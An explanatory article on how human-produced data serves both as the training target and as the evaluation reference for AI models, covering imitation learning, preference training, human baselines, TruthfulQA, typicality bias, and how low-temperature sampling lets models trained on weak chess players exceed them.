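# Human-Produced Data as a Reference Point for AI Performance and Evaluation

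## What does it mean to use human data as a reference point?

Human-produced data is the text, game moves, labels, ratings and finished work that people make and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to build and test their models. A model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Developers use human data as the target in training, and evaluators then use more of it to judge how good the model has become. Claims that a model is "only as good as the average person", or that it is "superhuman", depend on both uses and often fail to distinguish them.

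Medical question answering uses human data for both training and evaluation. Suppose someone types that they have had a headache for three days and their neck now feels stiff, and asks whether to wait. A large language model (a model that learns mainly from text) writes a reply. Physicians helped shape that reply, and physicians may also judge its quality. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who review example responses, describe ideal behaviour and point out failures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, company executives say the network helps both to train and to evaluate the health features.

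### People as the target of training

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the model so that the token the author wrote becomes more probable. If the training text often contains the words "a stiff neck with fever can be a sign of", mostly followed by "meningitis" and now and then by "flu", the model's probabilities move towards those frequencies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage pre-training and puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. The people who wrote those examples are the model's sources. For a medical question, they presumably include physicians and textbook authors, but also patients on forums, journalists and supplement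 sellers.

Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text rather than one that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Meta model that had only been pre-trained. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced the right name and then continued with unrelated web text. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, more selective dataset. When they fine-tune on demonstrations, the dataset consists of questions paired with good answers, and the training task is still to predict the next token. For example, a physician might write a good reply to a worried person with a stiff neck, and the model learns to produce similar replies.

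Both stages are forms of imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what its sources did in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as learning how to act by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called "the expert". That word fits a physician writing demonstrations, but "source" is the safer term because pre-training also uses text from people whose proficiency nobody has established, such as those who posted about headaches.

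People can often tell which of two answers they prefer, even when they find it hard to spell out what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these preferences to train a language model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and human raters mark the better ones. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, a demonstration pulls the model, token by token, towards one specific response, whereas preference training works on the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid. In preference training, people contribute judgements about answers, and no person needs to have written the preferred answer.

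Preference training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for its own outputs instead of from examples to copy. The score doesn't have to come from human preferences. If a medical exam question has one correct option, a simple program can compare the model's final choice with a stored answer and reward a match. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) points out that both methods still rely on human annotation, for preference pairs in the first and reference answers in the second. Other methods combine the two. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revise rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer to a given medical question should visibly do, and the rubrics then guide the model's training.

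### People as the measure in evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different models are tested on the same tasks. Human work can enter a benchmark at several points, and it is easy to lose track of which one a comparison uses.

The simplest reference point is the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. People usually write or check it, and it suits questions with one right option. Our stiff-neck question has no single right option, since many differently worded replies would be acceptable. For questions like this, an evaluator can compare the model's reply with a reference output, a piece of human work of the same kind. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in many languages, uses reference answers verified by experts. A language model grades the replies, with instructions to score agreement with the reference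 and disregard wording, length and style.

The standard can also be a rater's judgement instead of a fixed text. OpenAI had one group of physicians write responses to representative health conversations and had a separate panel of physicians compare those with the model's responses on criteria including accuracy, communication and completeness. The panel's members were the raters, while the physicians who wrote responses supplied a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks given to the model.

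These positions put different limits on what a model can show. A model can score higher than a human baseline. With a human answer key, it can at most match every entry, and it loses a mark for a correct answer wherever the key is wrong. A human rater can reward an answer better than any the rater would have written, but only if the rater can recognise it as better. Knowing that a model "reached 95%" is therefore not enough to compare it with people unless their score is also known, and "physicians preferred the model" doesn't establish whether either answer was right beyond physicians' opinion.

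Human data used for training can also overlap with human data used for evaluation. The simplest case is data contamination, where benchmark questions appear in the training text and the model can repeat an answer it has already seen. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend private test questions for this reason in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people across ten cognitive abilities. A subtler overlap can come from the people who supply the data. *ClinAlign* uses rubrics revised by physicians as a training signal, and OpenAI's health evaluations use rubrics written by physicians to score models. If the same physicians, or physicians with the same training and habits, supply both, a high score partly shows that the model has learned what those physicians like to see. Their preferences may well match what helps the patient,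 but the score alone cannot establish that.

Saturation describes the state of a benchmark rather than of a model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. The definition deliberately leaves out human performance. Suppose physicians average 80% on a medical benchmark while the leading models score 83%, 88% and 94%. With enough questions, all three models are clearly above the physicians, and the benchmark still ranks them. If the leading models instead all score about 60%, they are well below the physicians, but the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

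### The claim that a model should perform like an average person

The claim to be tested is that a model that learns from human examples is copying people, so it should perform about as well as an average human.

The idea that human data limits what a model can do comes in stronger and weaker forms. Ted Chiang, in The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), considers a program that writes a long story from a short prompt and so has to fill in everything the user left open. Chiang writes that one way to do this is to take "an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he says gives the least interesting choices available. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, challenge a technical version, which holds that a model trained only to match the distribution of human outputs can at best equal an expert among its sources. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis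 say that an imitator is not, in general, meant to outperform its expert, but note that some methods are built to do so.

Chiang's version of the claim concerns the middle of the human range, while the version in *Transcendence* concerns its top. A medical model could be much better than its average source and still worse than its best one, which would refute Chiang's version but not the other. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" only for a trained model that scores higher than the best of its sources.

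"Average" needs at least as much care, because it can refer to three quantities that come apart even in tiny examples.

The reference point can be the **average score of the sources**. If three physicians answer the same three questions, and each gets two right and misses a different one, each scores 67%, so their average is also 67%.

The reference point can also be the most common answer among the sources. In the same example, two of the three physicians are right on every question, so the majority answer scores 100%. Voting helps here because the physicians' errors are scattered, but it can hurt when errors are shared. If two of the three share the same mistaken belief on each question, the average score is 33% and the majority scores zero. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the mean score from the majority vote, and their argument depends on the difference.

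**A typical member of the public** may have written nothing about medicine and so may not be among the sources. They might get one of three specialist questions right by guessing, regardless of how the physicians answered. People who write about a subject are not a random sample of the population, and a prolific writer contributes far more training text than someone who posts once. The average of what people have written about meningitis is therefore a poor guide to what an average person knows about it, and could overstate or understate that knowledge.

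Chiang's "average of the choices" seems closest to the most common answer, since the most predictable choice is also the dullest. People who say that a chatbot can only be a mediocre doctor probably mean the average score of its sources or of the public, and it isn't always clear which. Next-token prediction keeps the sources' different answers separate instead of blending them. If half the sources give a dose of 5 milligrams and half give 50, it gives each dose about half the probability, whereas a blend would be 27.5 milligrams, which nobody recommended. The effect on the model's score can be worked out mathematically.

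### Which people, which tasks, which conditions

The term "human-level" has all these ambiguities and some of its own. If a medical model scores 70% on a set of written questions where a sample of the general public scores 35% and specialists score 85%, it is far above human level compared with the public but clearly below it compared with specialists.

Using "the general public" as a reference point still requires deciding whom to test. Burnell and colleagues propose testing adults who reflect the make-up of the population and have completed upper secondary school or an equivalent, on the grounds that many real-world abilities mature in adulthood and through schooling. They also distinguish a system that beats the sample's median on all ten abilities from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, though either could be called "human-level".

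The choice of tasks matters because ability on one task is weak evidence of ability on another. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged", meaning that they do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. In medicine, a written exchange is also only part of the job. A physician with the stiff-necked patient in the room would examine the neck. Comparing written replies leaves that skill out for both sides, which puts the physician at a disadvantage.

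A human baseline also depends on the conditions in which people work. The physicians who wrote responses for OpenAI had unlimited time and access to the internet, but no AI. A physician with ten minutes between appointments would supply a different baseline, and so would one who could consult a model. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This is difficult because AI products usually come bundled with search and other software. They favour testing the whole bundle, but concede that crediting a system with what its tools add is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

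Two sets of guidelines address these concerns by specifying what a report should contain. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards 10 out of 15 points on this item for stating human performance and all 15 only if the developers also explain how they obtained the figure. It also expects them to say whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires anyone who calls a baseline "expert" to give the participants' field and their education or relevant experience. It also mentions the case in which people were graded only on questions that matched their expertise. A cardiologist graded only on cardiology would set a much higher baseline than the same cardiologist graded on all of medicine. A report that met these requirements would need a clumsier claim than "human-level", such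 as that the model scored higher on 500 written general-practice questions than the median of 40 practising family doctors, who had an hour for each question and could use the internet but not AI.

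## Why does imitation pull a model towards the human average?

Under a few simplifying assumptions, a model that learns to predict what people wrote ends up with the average score of those people. This follows from the training loss, the number that training minimizes. Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer in its training text. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

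### From the training loss to the average score

Take a question x that k sources have answered, and let f_i(y|x) be the probability that source i gives answer y. If every source contributes equally, each answer appears in the data with frequency

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

*Transcendence* (Zhang and colleagues) calls this the mixture of the sources. If the model gives answer y the probability f(y|x), its average loss on the question is −Σ f̄(y|x) log f(y|x). This loss is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the spread of the sources' answers, so the model can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between f and f̄. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture exactly.

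Two invented cases show how imitation affects accuracy. In case A, the authors who get a question wrong are split among three different answers, as might happen with an obscure drug dose. In case B, more than half of the authors share one misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

| Share of authors giving | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 40% | 35% |
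| the most common wrong answer | 25% | 55% |
| other wrong answers | 20% and 15% | 10% |

In case A, a model that matches the authors' percentages has an average loss of 1.32 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 97% and each of the others 1% would be a far better guide to the dose. But its average loss is 2.78, because 60% of the authors wrote an answer to which it gives only 1%. Training would push its probability for the right answer back towards 40%, because the loss depends on what the authors wrote, not on which answer is true.

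Let the reward r(x, y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a temperature setting of 1, the model draws each answer with the probability it has learned, so its expected reward is Σ f̄(y|x) r(x, y). This is linear in f̄, and f̄ is a mixture of the sources, so the model's expected reward is the mean of the sources' expected rewards. The model is right 40% of the time in case A and 35% in case B, the same as an author picked at random.

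An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one source scores as high as the model or higher, whatever the sources and test questions (Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*). The model equals its best source only if all the sources score the same. If each author in case A sticks to one answer, 40 in every 100 authors score full marks on the question, and the model that learned from them scores 40%.

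### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. Real models have neither advantage, and can do worse than the average of their sources. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643, and presumably few of the people who wrote about multiplication would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

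The proof also draws the sources equally for every question. This matters less than it seems if some people simply write more than others, because the model then earns a weighted average, which still can't exceed the best source. It matters a lot if the weights change from question to question. Suppose a cardiologist and a dermatologist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. If both answer everything, they each average 70% and so does the model. If each writes only about their own field, the training answers always come from the person who is good at the question, and the model scores 90% across both fields. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal weighting could let a model pass its best source, and leave the analysis to future work. (They also show that a lower temperature can do it.)

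Training methods can deliberately give some demonstrators more weight than others. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, point out that standard imitation learning treats all demonstrators alike and so picks up the weaknesses of the poor ones. Their method labels each demonstration with the person who produced it, but not with how skilled they are. The learner then estimates each person's skill in each situation, along with the best policy that would explain all the demonstrations. A skill of 1 means the person follows the best policy, and a skill near 0 means their choices are close to random. Across simulated tasks, robot control and chess endgames, the method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average.

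That result suggests that much of the pull towards the average comes from discarding information about who wrote what. But the method assumes that unskilled people make random errors, which fits case A reasonably well. In case B, the people who share the misconception agree with one another more than anyone else does, so the method could well mistake them for the experts.

### How the prompt changes whose average it is

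Ordinary web text rarely comes with reliable information about its author's skill, but it contains clues. Someone who writes "nuchal rigidity" is more likely to be a clinician than someone who writes "my neck is killing me lol". A model has to use such clues to predict the next words well, because the two writers tend to continue differently. The general form of the mixture is Σ w_i(x) f_i(y|x), where w_i(x) is the probability that source i wrote the text so far, x, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that source i would continue it with y.

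Suppose that in case B a quarter of the authors are clinicians, who are right 80% of the time, and everybody else is right 20% of the time. The overall average is 35%, as before. If the question is phrased in a way that is nine times as common among clinicians, three quarters of the people who write like that are clinicians, and the model should be right 65% of the time. If the phrasing is nine times as common among the others, the model should be right only 22% of the time. Each figure is an average over the people who use that phrasing. Even with a prompt that only a clinician could have written, the model should be right 80% of the time, no more often than the clinicians themselves.

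*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar mechanism. Its "persona hypothesis" is that a model groups sources with shared features and uses the group to tell true statements from false ones and to predict how a source would behave in new contexts. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and from an artificial set-up.

The TruthfulQA experiments give a rough idea of the size of the effect in an older model. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 12.5% of the questions with a prompt designed to make it less truthful, and to 58.1% with one designed to make it more truthful. However, "no comment" counts as a true answer, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 10.9% to 21.4%. Four other prompts scored between 18.2% and 24.0% on this second measure. So the harmful prompt roughly halved the share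 of true and informative answers, while the helpful one mostly made the model's answers less informative. The prompts also differed in more than how expert they sounded, so this is only indirect evidence that style selects a group of authors.

It is less clear how far this applies to current assistants. Developers fine-tune them on demonstrations and preferences, which presumably fixes much of the weighting in advance, whatever the user's spelling. The temperature-1 result also doesn't carry over directly, because its derivation describes a model that has only been pre-trained, and later training changes the probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that a fine-tuned model may describe a spread of answers but fail to reproduce it when asked for one answer at a time, and traces the failure to training after pre-training.

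### Copied falsehoods: the case of TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to look for case B in real models. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it likely. GPT-3's answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack is probably one, since people write that, and a better fit to the data would make the answer more likely. Its multiplication error isn't one, since a better fit would remove it.

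The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. The models answered at temperature 0, meaning they always chose the most probable next token. In case B, a model answering this way would give the misconception almost every time, instead of 55% of the time.

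The best model, GPT-3 with the helpful prompt, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for the one person tested. That person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The 36-point gap is too large to blame on that person being unusually careful, but one person's score is a weak basis for finer comparisons.

Larger models were generally less truthful. With the standard prompt, the share of true answers fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20% for the largest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The proposed explanation is that larger models fit the training text better, including its misconceptions.

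There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. First, the researchers had picked questions that the largest GPT-3 failed, which could have produced the trend by itself. But the average truth score on the 380 untested questions also fell, from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest, and another family of models showed a similar decline. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions wasn't the problem. The second doubt, which the data don't resolve as well, is that smaller models often earned credit by saying nothing useful. If only true and informative answers count, the smallest GPT-3 scored 14% and the largest 18%, so larger models didn't give fewer useful true answers, even though they asserted more falsehoods.

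Developers soon improved on these scores. Their methods, which Lin and colleagues list in an appendix, act on different parts of the mixture. Gopher's developers filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, which changes whose writing the model imitates. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if its context always included a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. InstructGPT learned from human preferences, and WebGPT could search the web. WebGPT did best, though still well below the human participant. Among the largest models, truthfulness rose with size again.

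By January 2025 the original trend had disappeared. The post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable, and that scores seem to improve with size even for models that have only been pre-trained. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to a human baseline, although nobody had measured one for the new two-option format. Pre-trained models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training substantially improves truthfulness.

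The post doesn't establish why larger pre-trained models stopped getting worse. They may be better at recognising from the wording that a question tests a popular myth, and so give more weight to people who debunk myths. They may also have seen the answers, since *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data. Separately, TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice format without seeing the questions, by exploiting patterns in the answer options. High scores on the old versions are therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped copying misconceptions, although the low scores of 2021 are still good evidence that GPT-3 did copy them.

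### Preference ratings add a pull towards familiar text

Preference training is supposed to correct the mixture, since raters can mark down the myths, but raters have biases too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and base the claim on findings from psychology, such as the tendency to like things more after repeated exposure.

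They model a rating as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a pre-trained model gives it, and ε is noise. The pre-trained model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, then of two equally good answers the more predictable one gets the higher rating.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters score answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The team estimated α at 0.57 using one pre-trained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference in typicality of one standard deviation raised the more typical answer's odds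 of being judged more helpful by 42% to 47%.

The team then looked at four more preference datasets, using five smaller pre-trained models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These checks are weaker than the HelpSteer result because one of the datasets contains GPT-4's ratings instead of people's, and because the team couldn't match the pairs on correctness, so raters who preferred correct answers might produce the same pattern. The HelpSteer result is somewhat uncertain too, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. If clear writing is also more predictable, part of α reflects a real difference in quality.

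What α does to the model depends on how preference training works. The training maximises the rating minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the pre-trained model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). The typicality term in r therefore contributes another factor of π_ref, raised to the power α/β, and the result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

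Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between likely and unlikely answers. Suppose γ = 2 and the raters can't tell right from wrong, so that r_true is the same for every answer. Squaring the probabilities in case A and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the right answer from 40% to 56%. In case B, the same calculation lowers the right answer from 35% to 28% and raises the misconception from 55% to 70%. Raters who know the truth can reverse this, but only if their preference for the right answer outweighs the typicality term. In case B, that preference has to multiply the right answer's odds against the misconception by about 2.5 just to make the two equally likely.

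Preference ratings and imitation pull a model towards different kinds of average. Imitation at temperature 1 gives the model the average score of its sources, and it produces rare answers as often as people did. Typicality bias in preference ratings moves the model towards the most common answer, which can be better or worse than the average. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, this bias mostly makes the model's answers more alike, which is close to Ted Chiang's complaint about the least interesting choices. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas.

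Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was when the model was asked directly. But a later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that the method does about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or worse. This weakens the case for the remedy more than the evidence for the bias, which the later paper didn't examine.

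### How much of the narrowing comes from the raters?

It is well established that models become less varied after pre-training. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which the number of plausible next steps fell from about 12 in pre-trained models to about 1.2 in models that had been trained further. It is much less certain that raters' preference for the familiar is the main cause.

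*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the outputs of an open model, Olmo 3, differed in meaning after successive stages of training, using 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. One version, built for step-by-step reasoning, lost 62% of its original diversity when developers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, and only another 4% in the preference training that followed. In a second version, built for direct answers, demonstrations removed 38% and preference training removed 23%.

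The reasoning version's demonstrations came from just two other models, while the second version's came from a wider range. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the difference, though the two versions also differed in other ways, and the second started from the first, which had already narrowed. If they are right, much of the loss of variety can be explained without any bias in the raters, because a model that faithfully reproduces a mixture of two sources will be about as varied as those sources.

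Some of the lost variety was also worth losing, because it consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct solutions, just 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of programming tasks, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, the variety among the 16 outputs fell from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to fewer than three, yet a language model judge rated the later stories better than the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time.

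Other studies also suggest that typicality bias plays a smaller or less regular role. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can also be more varied than the human text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that a reward model, which stands in for the raters during training, inherits some biases from the pre-trained model it is built on, even when the preference data stay the same. Those biases concern values more than familiarity, but they suggest that a pull towards the pre-training text could persist even if the raters were unbiased.

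Researchers can sometimes find the training data behind a stock pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern in AI-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

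## Can an imitator outperform the people it learned from?

An imitator can outperform its human sources under the right conditions. If every source answers every question, a model that reproduces their answers in the same proportions can't score higher than the best source. But lowering the temperature makes the model favour its most probable answer, which can raise its score above that of every source or push it below their average.

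### How low temperature becomes a majority vote

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence by the condition

R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i),

where f̂ is the trained model, f_i is source i, and R is the average reward over a chosen set of test questions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, R is simply the share of right answers. The model has to beat the best single source over the whole test, not just on a few questions.

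Language models usually apply a temperature τ by raising each learned probability p to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the model squares every probability, as the previous section did for γ = 2. Lower temperatures widen the gaps further. The table applies these temperatures to case A, where 60% of authors were wrong but split among three answers, and to case B, where 55% shared one misconception.

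| Temperature | Right answer, case A | Right answer, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

As τ nears 0, the model always gives the most common answer, just as a vote among the people it learned from would. People call this a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, and 40% is enough in case A. The vote cancels out independent errors but amplifies shared ones.

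When such a vote gives the right answer to one question, the model only ties with the authors who also got it right, so this isn't yet transcendence. The model outscores every author over many questions if different authors are right on different ones. Each author might then score 40% over the whole test while the model scores 100%. If the same 40 authors were right every time, the model would only match them.

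A real test would contain both kinds of question. Suppose the authors are all equally good overall, and the model always gives the most common answer. On questions like case A, the model scores 100% and the authors score 40%. On questions like case B, the model scores zero and the authors score 35%. The model outscores the authors if more than about 37% of the questions are like case A. Choosing the most common answer can therefore beat the individual authors even when they share many misconceptions, as long as scattered errors are also common.

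Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model that always gives its most probable answer beats the best source, then the model also beats that source at every temperature below some threshold, and the converse holds too. Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the one above but has the same limit. They also describe two situations in which the vote is certain to help.

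A model can outperform a person even if that person is its only source. Suppose the person knows the right answer to a question with five options but picks at random 70% of the time. The right answer then comes up 44% of the time and each wrong one 14%, so a model that learns these frequencies and is sampled at low temperature is always right.

The other involves specialists who are perfect in their own field and guess everywhere else. With ten fields and four options per question, each specialist scores 32.5% on a test that covers all ten fields equally. On any question, one specialist and nine guessers together give the right answer 32.5% of the time and each wrong option 22.5%. That lead is enough for a low-temperature model to score 100%.

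The guesses must be random, though. If the nine outsiders pick one particular wrong option 40% of the time and each of the other three options 20%, the wrong option gets 36% of all answers and the right one 28%. A fairly mild shared bias among the outsiders is therefore enough to make the model wrong on questions that its specialist source could answer perfectly.

### Chess models trained on weak players

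Chess is convenient for studying transcendence because every player a model learns from has a rating. Zhang and colleagues used about one billion games from 2023, all played on the online chess server Lichess. They made three training sets by removing players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate model on each. The models, named ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each has 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards.

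Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, and the models learned to predict the next character. The team gave them no board, rules or player ratings. To measure their strength, the team had each model play Stockfish, a chess program, 100 times at each of three difficulty levels. The team had already calculated that these levels corresponded to Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

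At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. ChessFormer 1500 reached about the level of its strongest sources but didn't exceed them. At temperatures near 1, no model exceeded its sources, as the theory predicts.

For ChessFormer 1000, this is a very large gain. In rating systems of this kind, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% against them. But in their plain-language account of the work, Zhang and colleagues give the rating of an average player as around 1500. So the model comfortably beat all of its sources but was only about as good as an average player. Transcendence is a comparison with the people in the training data, so if those people are weak, a model can transcend them and still fall well short of expert play.

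The idea for the experiment came from Maia 1, an earlier chess model that learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1200, yet plays at about 1500. Maia is a different type of neural network, so the effect probably isn't specific to ChessFormer.

**Where the gain arises.** A weak player can play reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote should remove many blunders while changing the ordinary moves very little. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at τ = 0.001. For every move, they sampled 100 moves from the same model in that position at τ = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate how each would change the chance of winning.

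The low-temperature move raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. At low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23% at τ = 1. These small improvements can add up to a 500-point rating gain because the games lasted 38 moves on average, which gave the model many chances to avoid a mistake.

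The team thinks the third model didn't improve on its sources because stronger players' moves are less diverse. They took a million games from each training set and calculated the entropy of players' moves in positions that had come up more than 100 times. Entropy is zero if everyone plays the same move and highest if all legal moves are equally common. It was highest among players below 1000, lower in the set that went up to 1300, and lowest in the set that went up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who makes scattered mistakes. Presumably, a larger share of better players' mistakes comes from things that most people at their level don't understand.

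This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The evidence comes from only three training sets, and most positions after about move 16 are unique, so the measure covers mainly openings and endgames. Entropy also measures only how much players disagree, not whether their most common move is good. Another possible explanation is that a 50-million-parameter model playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500, whoever it learns from. All three models ended up near that rating, which is what such a ceiling would produce. Training a much larger model on the same three sets of games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

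### Scattered errors in an artificial world

In real chess games, nobody controls which mistakes the players share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial world in which the researchers could decide what each source knew. It contains about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts, such as where someone died. Because the researchers made up all the names, a model can't have learned these facts anywhere else. Each simulated source has its own copy of the facts, with some replaced by errors of the same type, such as the wrong place of death. The sources write short paragraphs, a small language model learns from them, and the researchers test how many of the true facts it can complete.

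"A Taxonomy of Transcendence" distinguishes three ways for a model to exceed its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. Denoising works like a majority vote among sources that all write about everything and make independent errors. With 100 sources that each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0 but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1.

This works because about 20 of the 100 sources give the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong ones. With only five such sources, one would be right on average, and the model could not distinguish its answer from the other four. The number of sources therefore matters a great deal, even when each source is no more accurate.

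### Specialists who write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes voting unreliable. Selection can avoid this problem if people write more about the subjects they know, so that the training text on each subject comes mostly from people who are good at it. The model then doesn't need a low temperature to outperform its sources.

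For two sources, a and b, they derive a condition that must hold for this to work. Let r_a(x) be source a's expected reward on question x, and g_a(x) the probability that an answer to x in the training text comes from source a. The model's reward is the weighted average g_a r_a + g_b r_b. To beat source a, it must gain more over the whole test from the questions where b is better than it loses from those where b is worse. The same holds the other way round for source b. Adding the two requirements gives Theorem 2.1:

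E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, the source who writes more on a question must tend to be the one who is better at it.

The cardiologist and dermatologist from the previous section are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% across both fields. If each writes three quarters of the answers in their own field, the model is right 80% of the time (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%), which is better than either doctor. If each wrote three quarters of the answers in the other's field, the model would score only 60%.

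The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose source a is right 90% of the time on everything, source b is right 50% of the time, and a writes nine tenths of the text. The condition holds because the better source writes more, but the model scores 86%, which is below a's 90%. Selection can't help the model beat a here, because that requires sources with different strengths, and a is better than b at everything.

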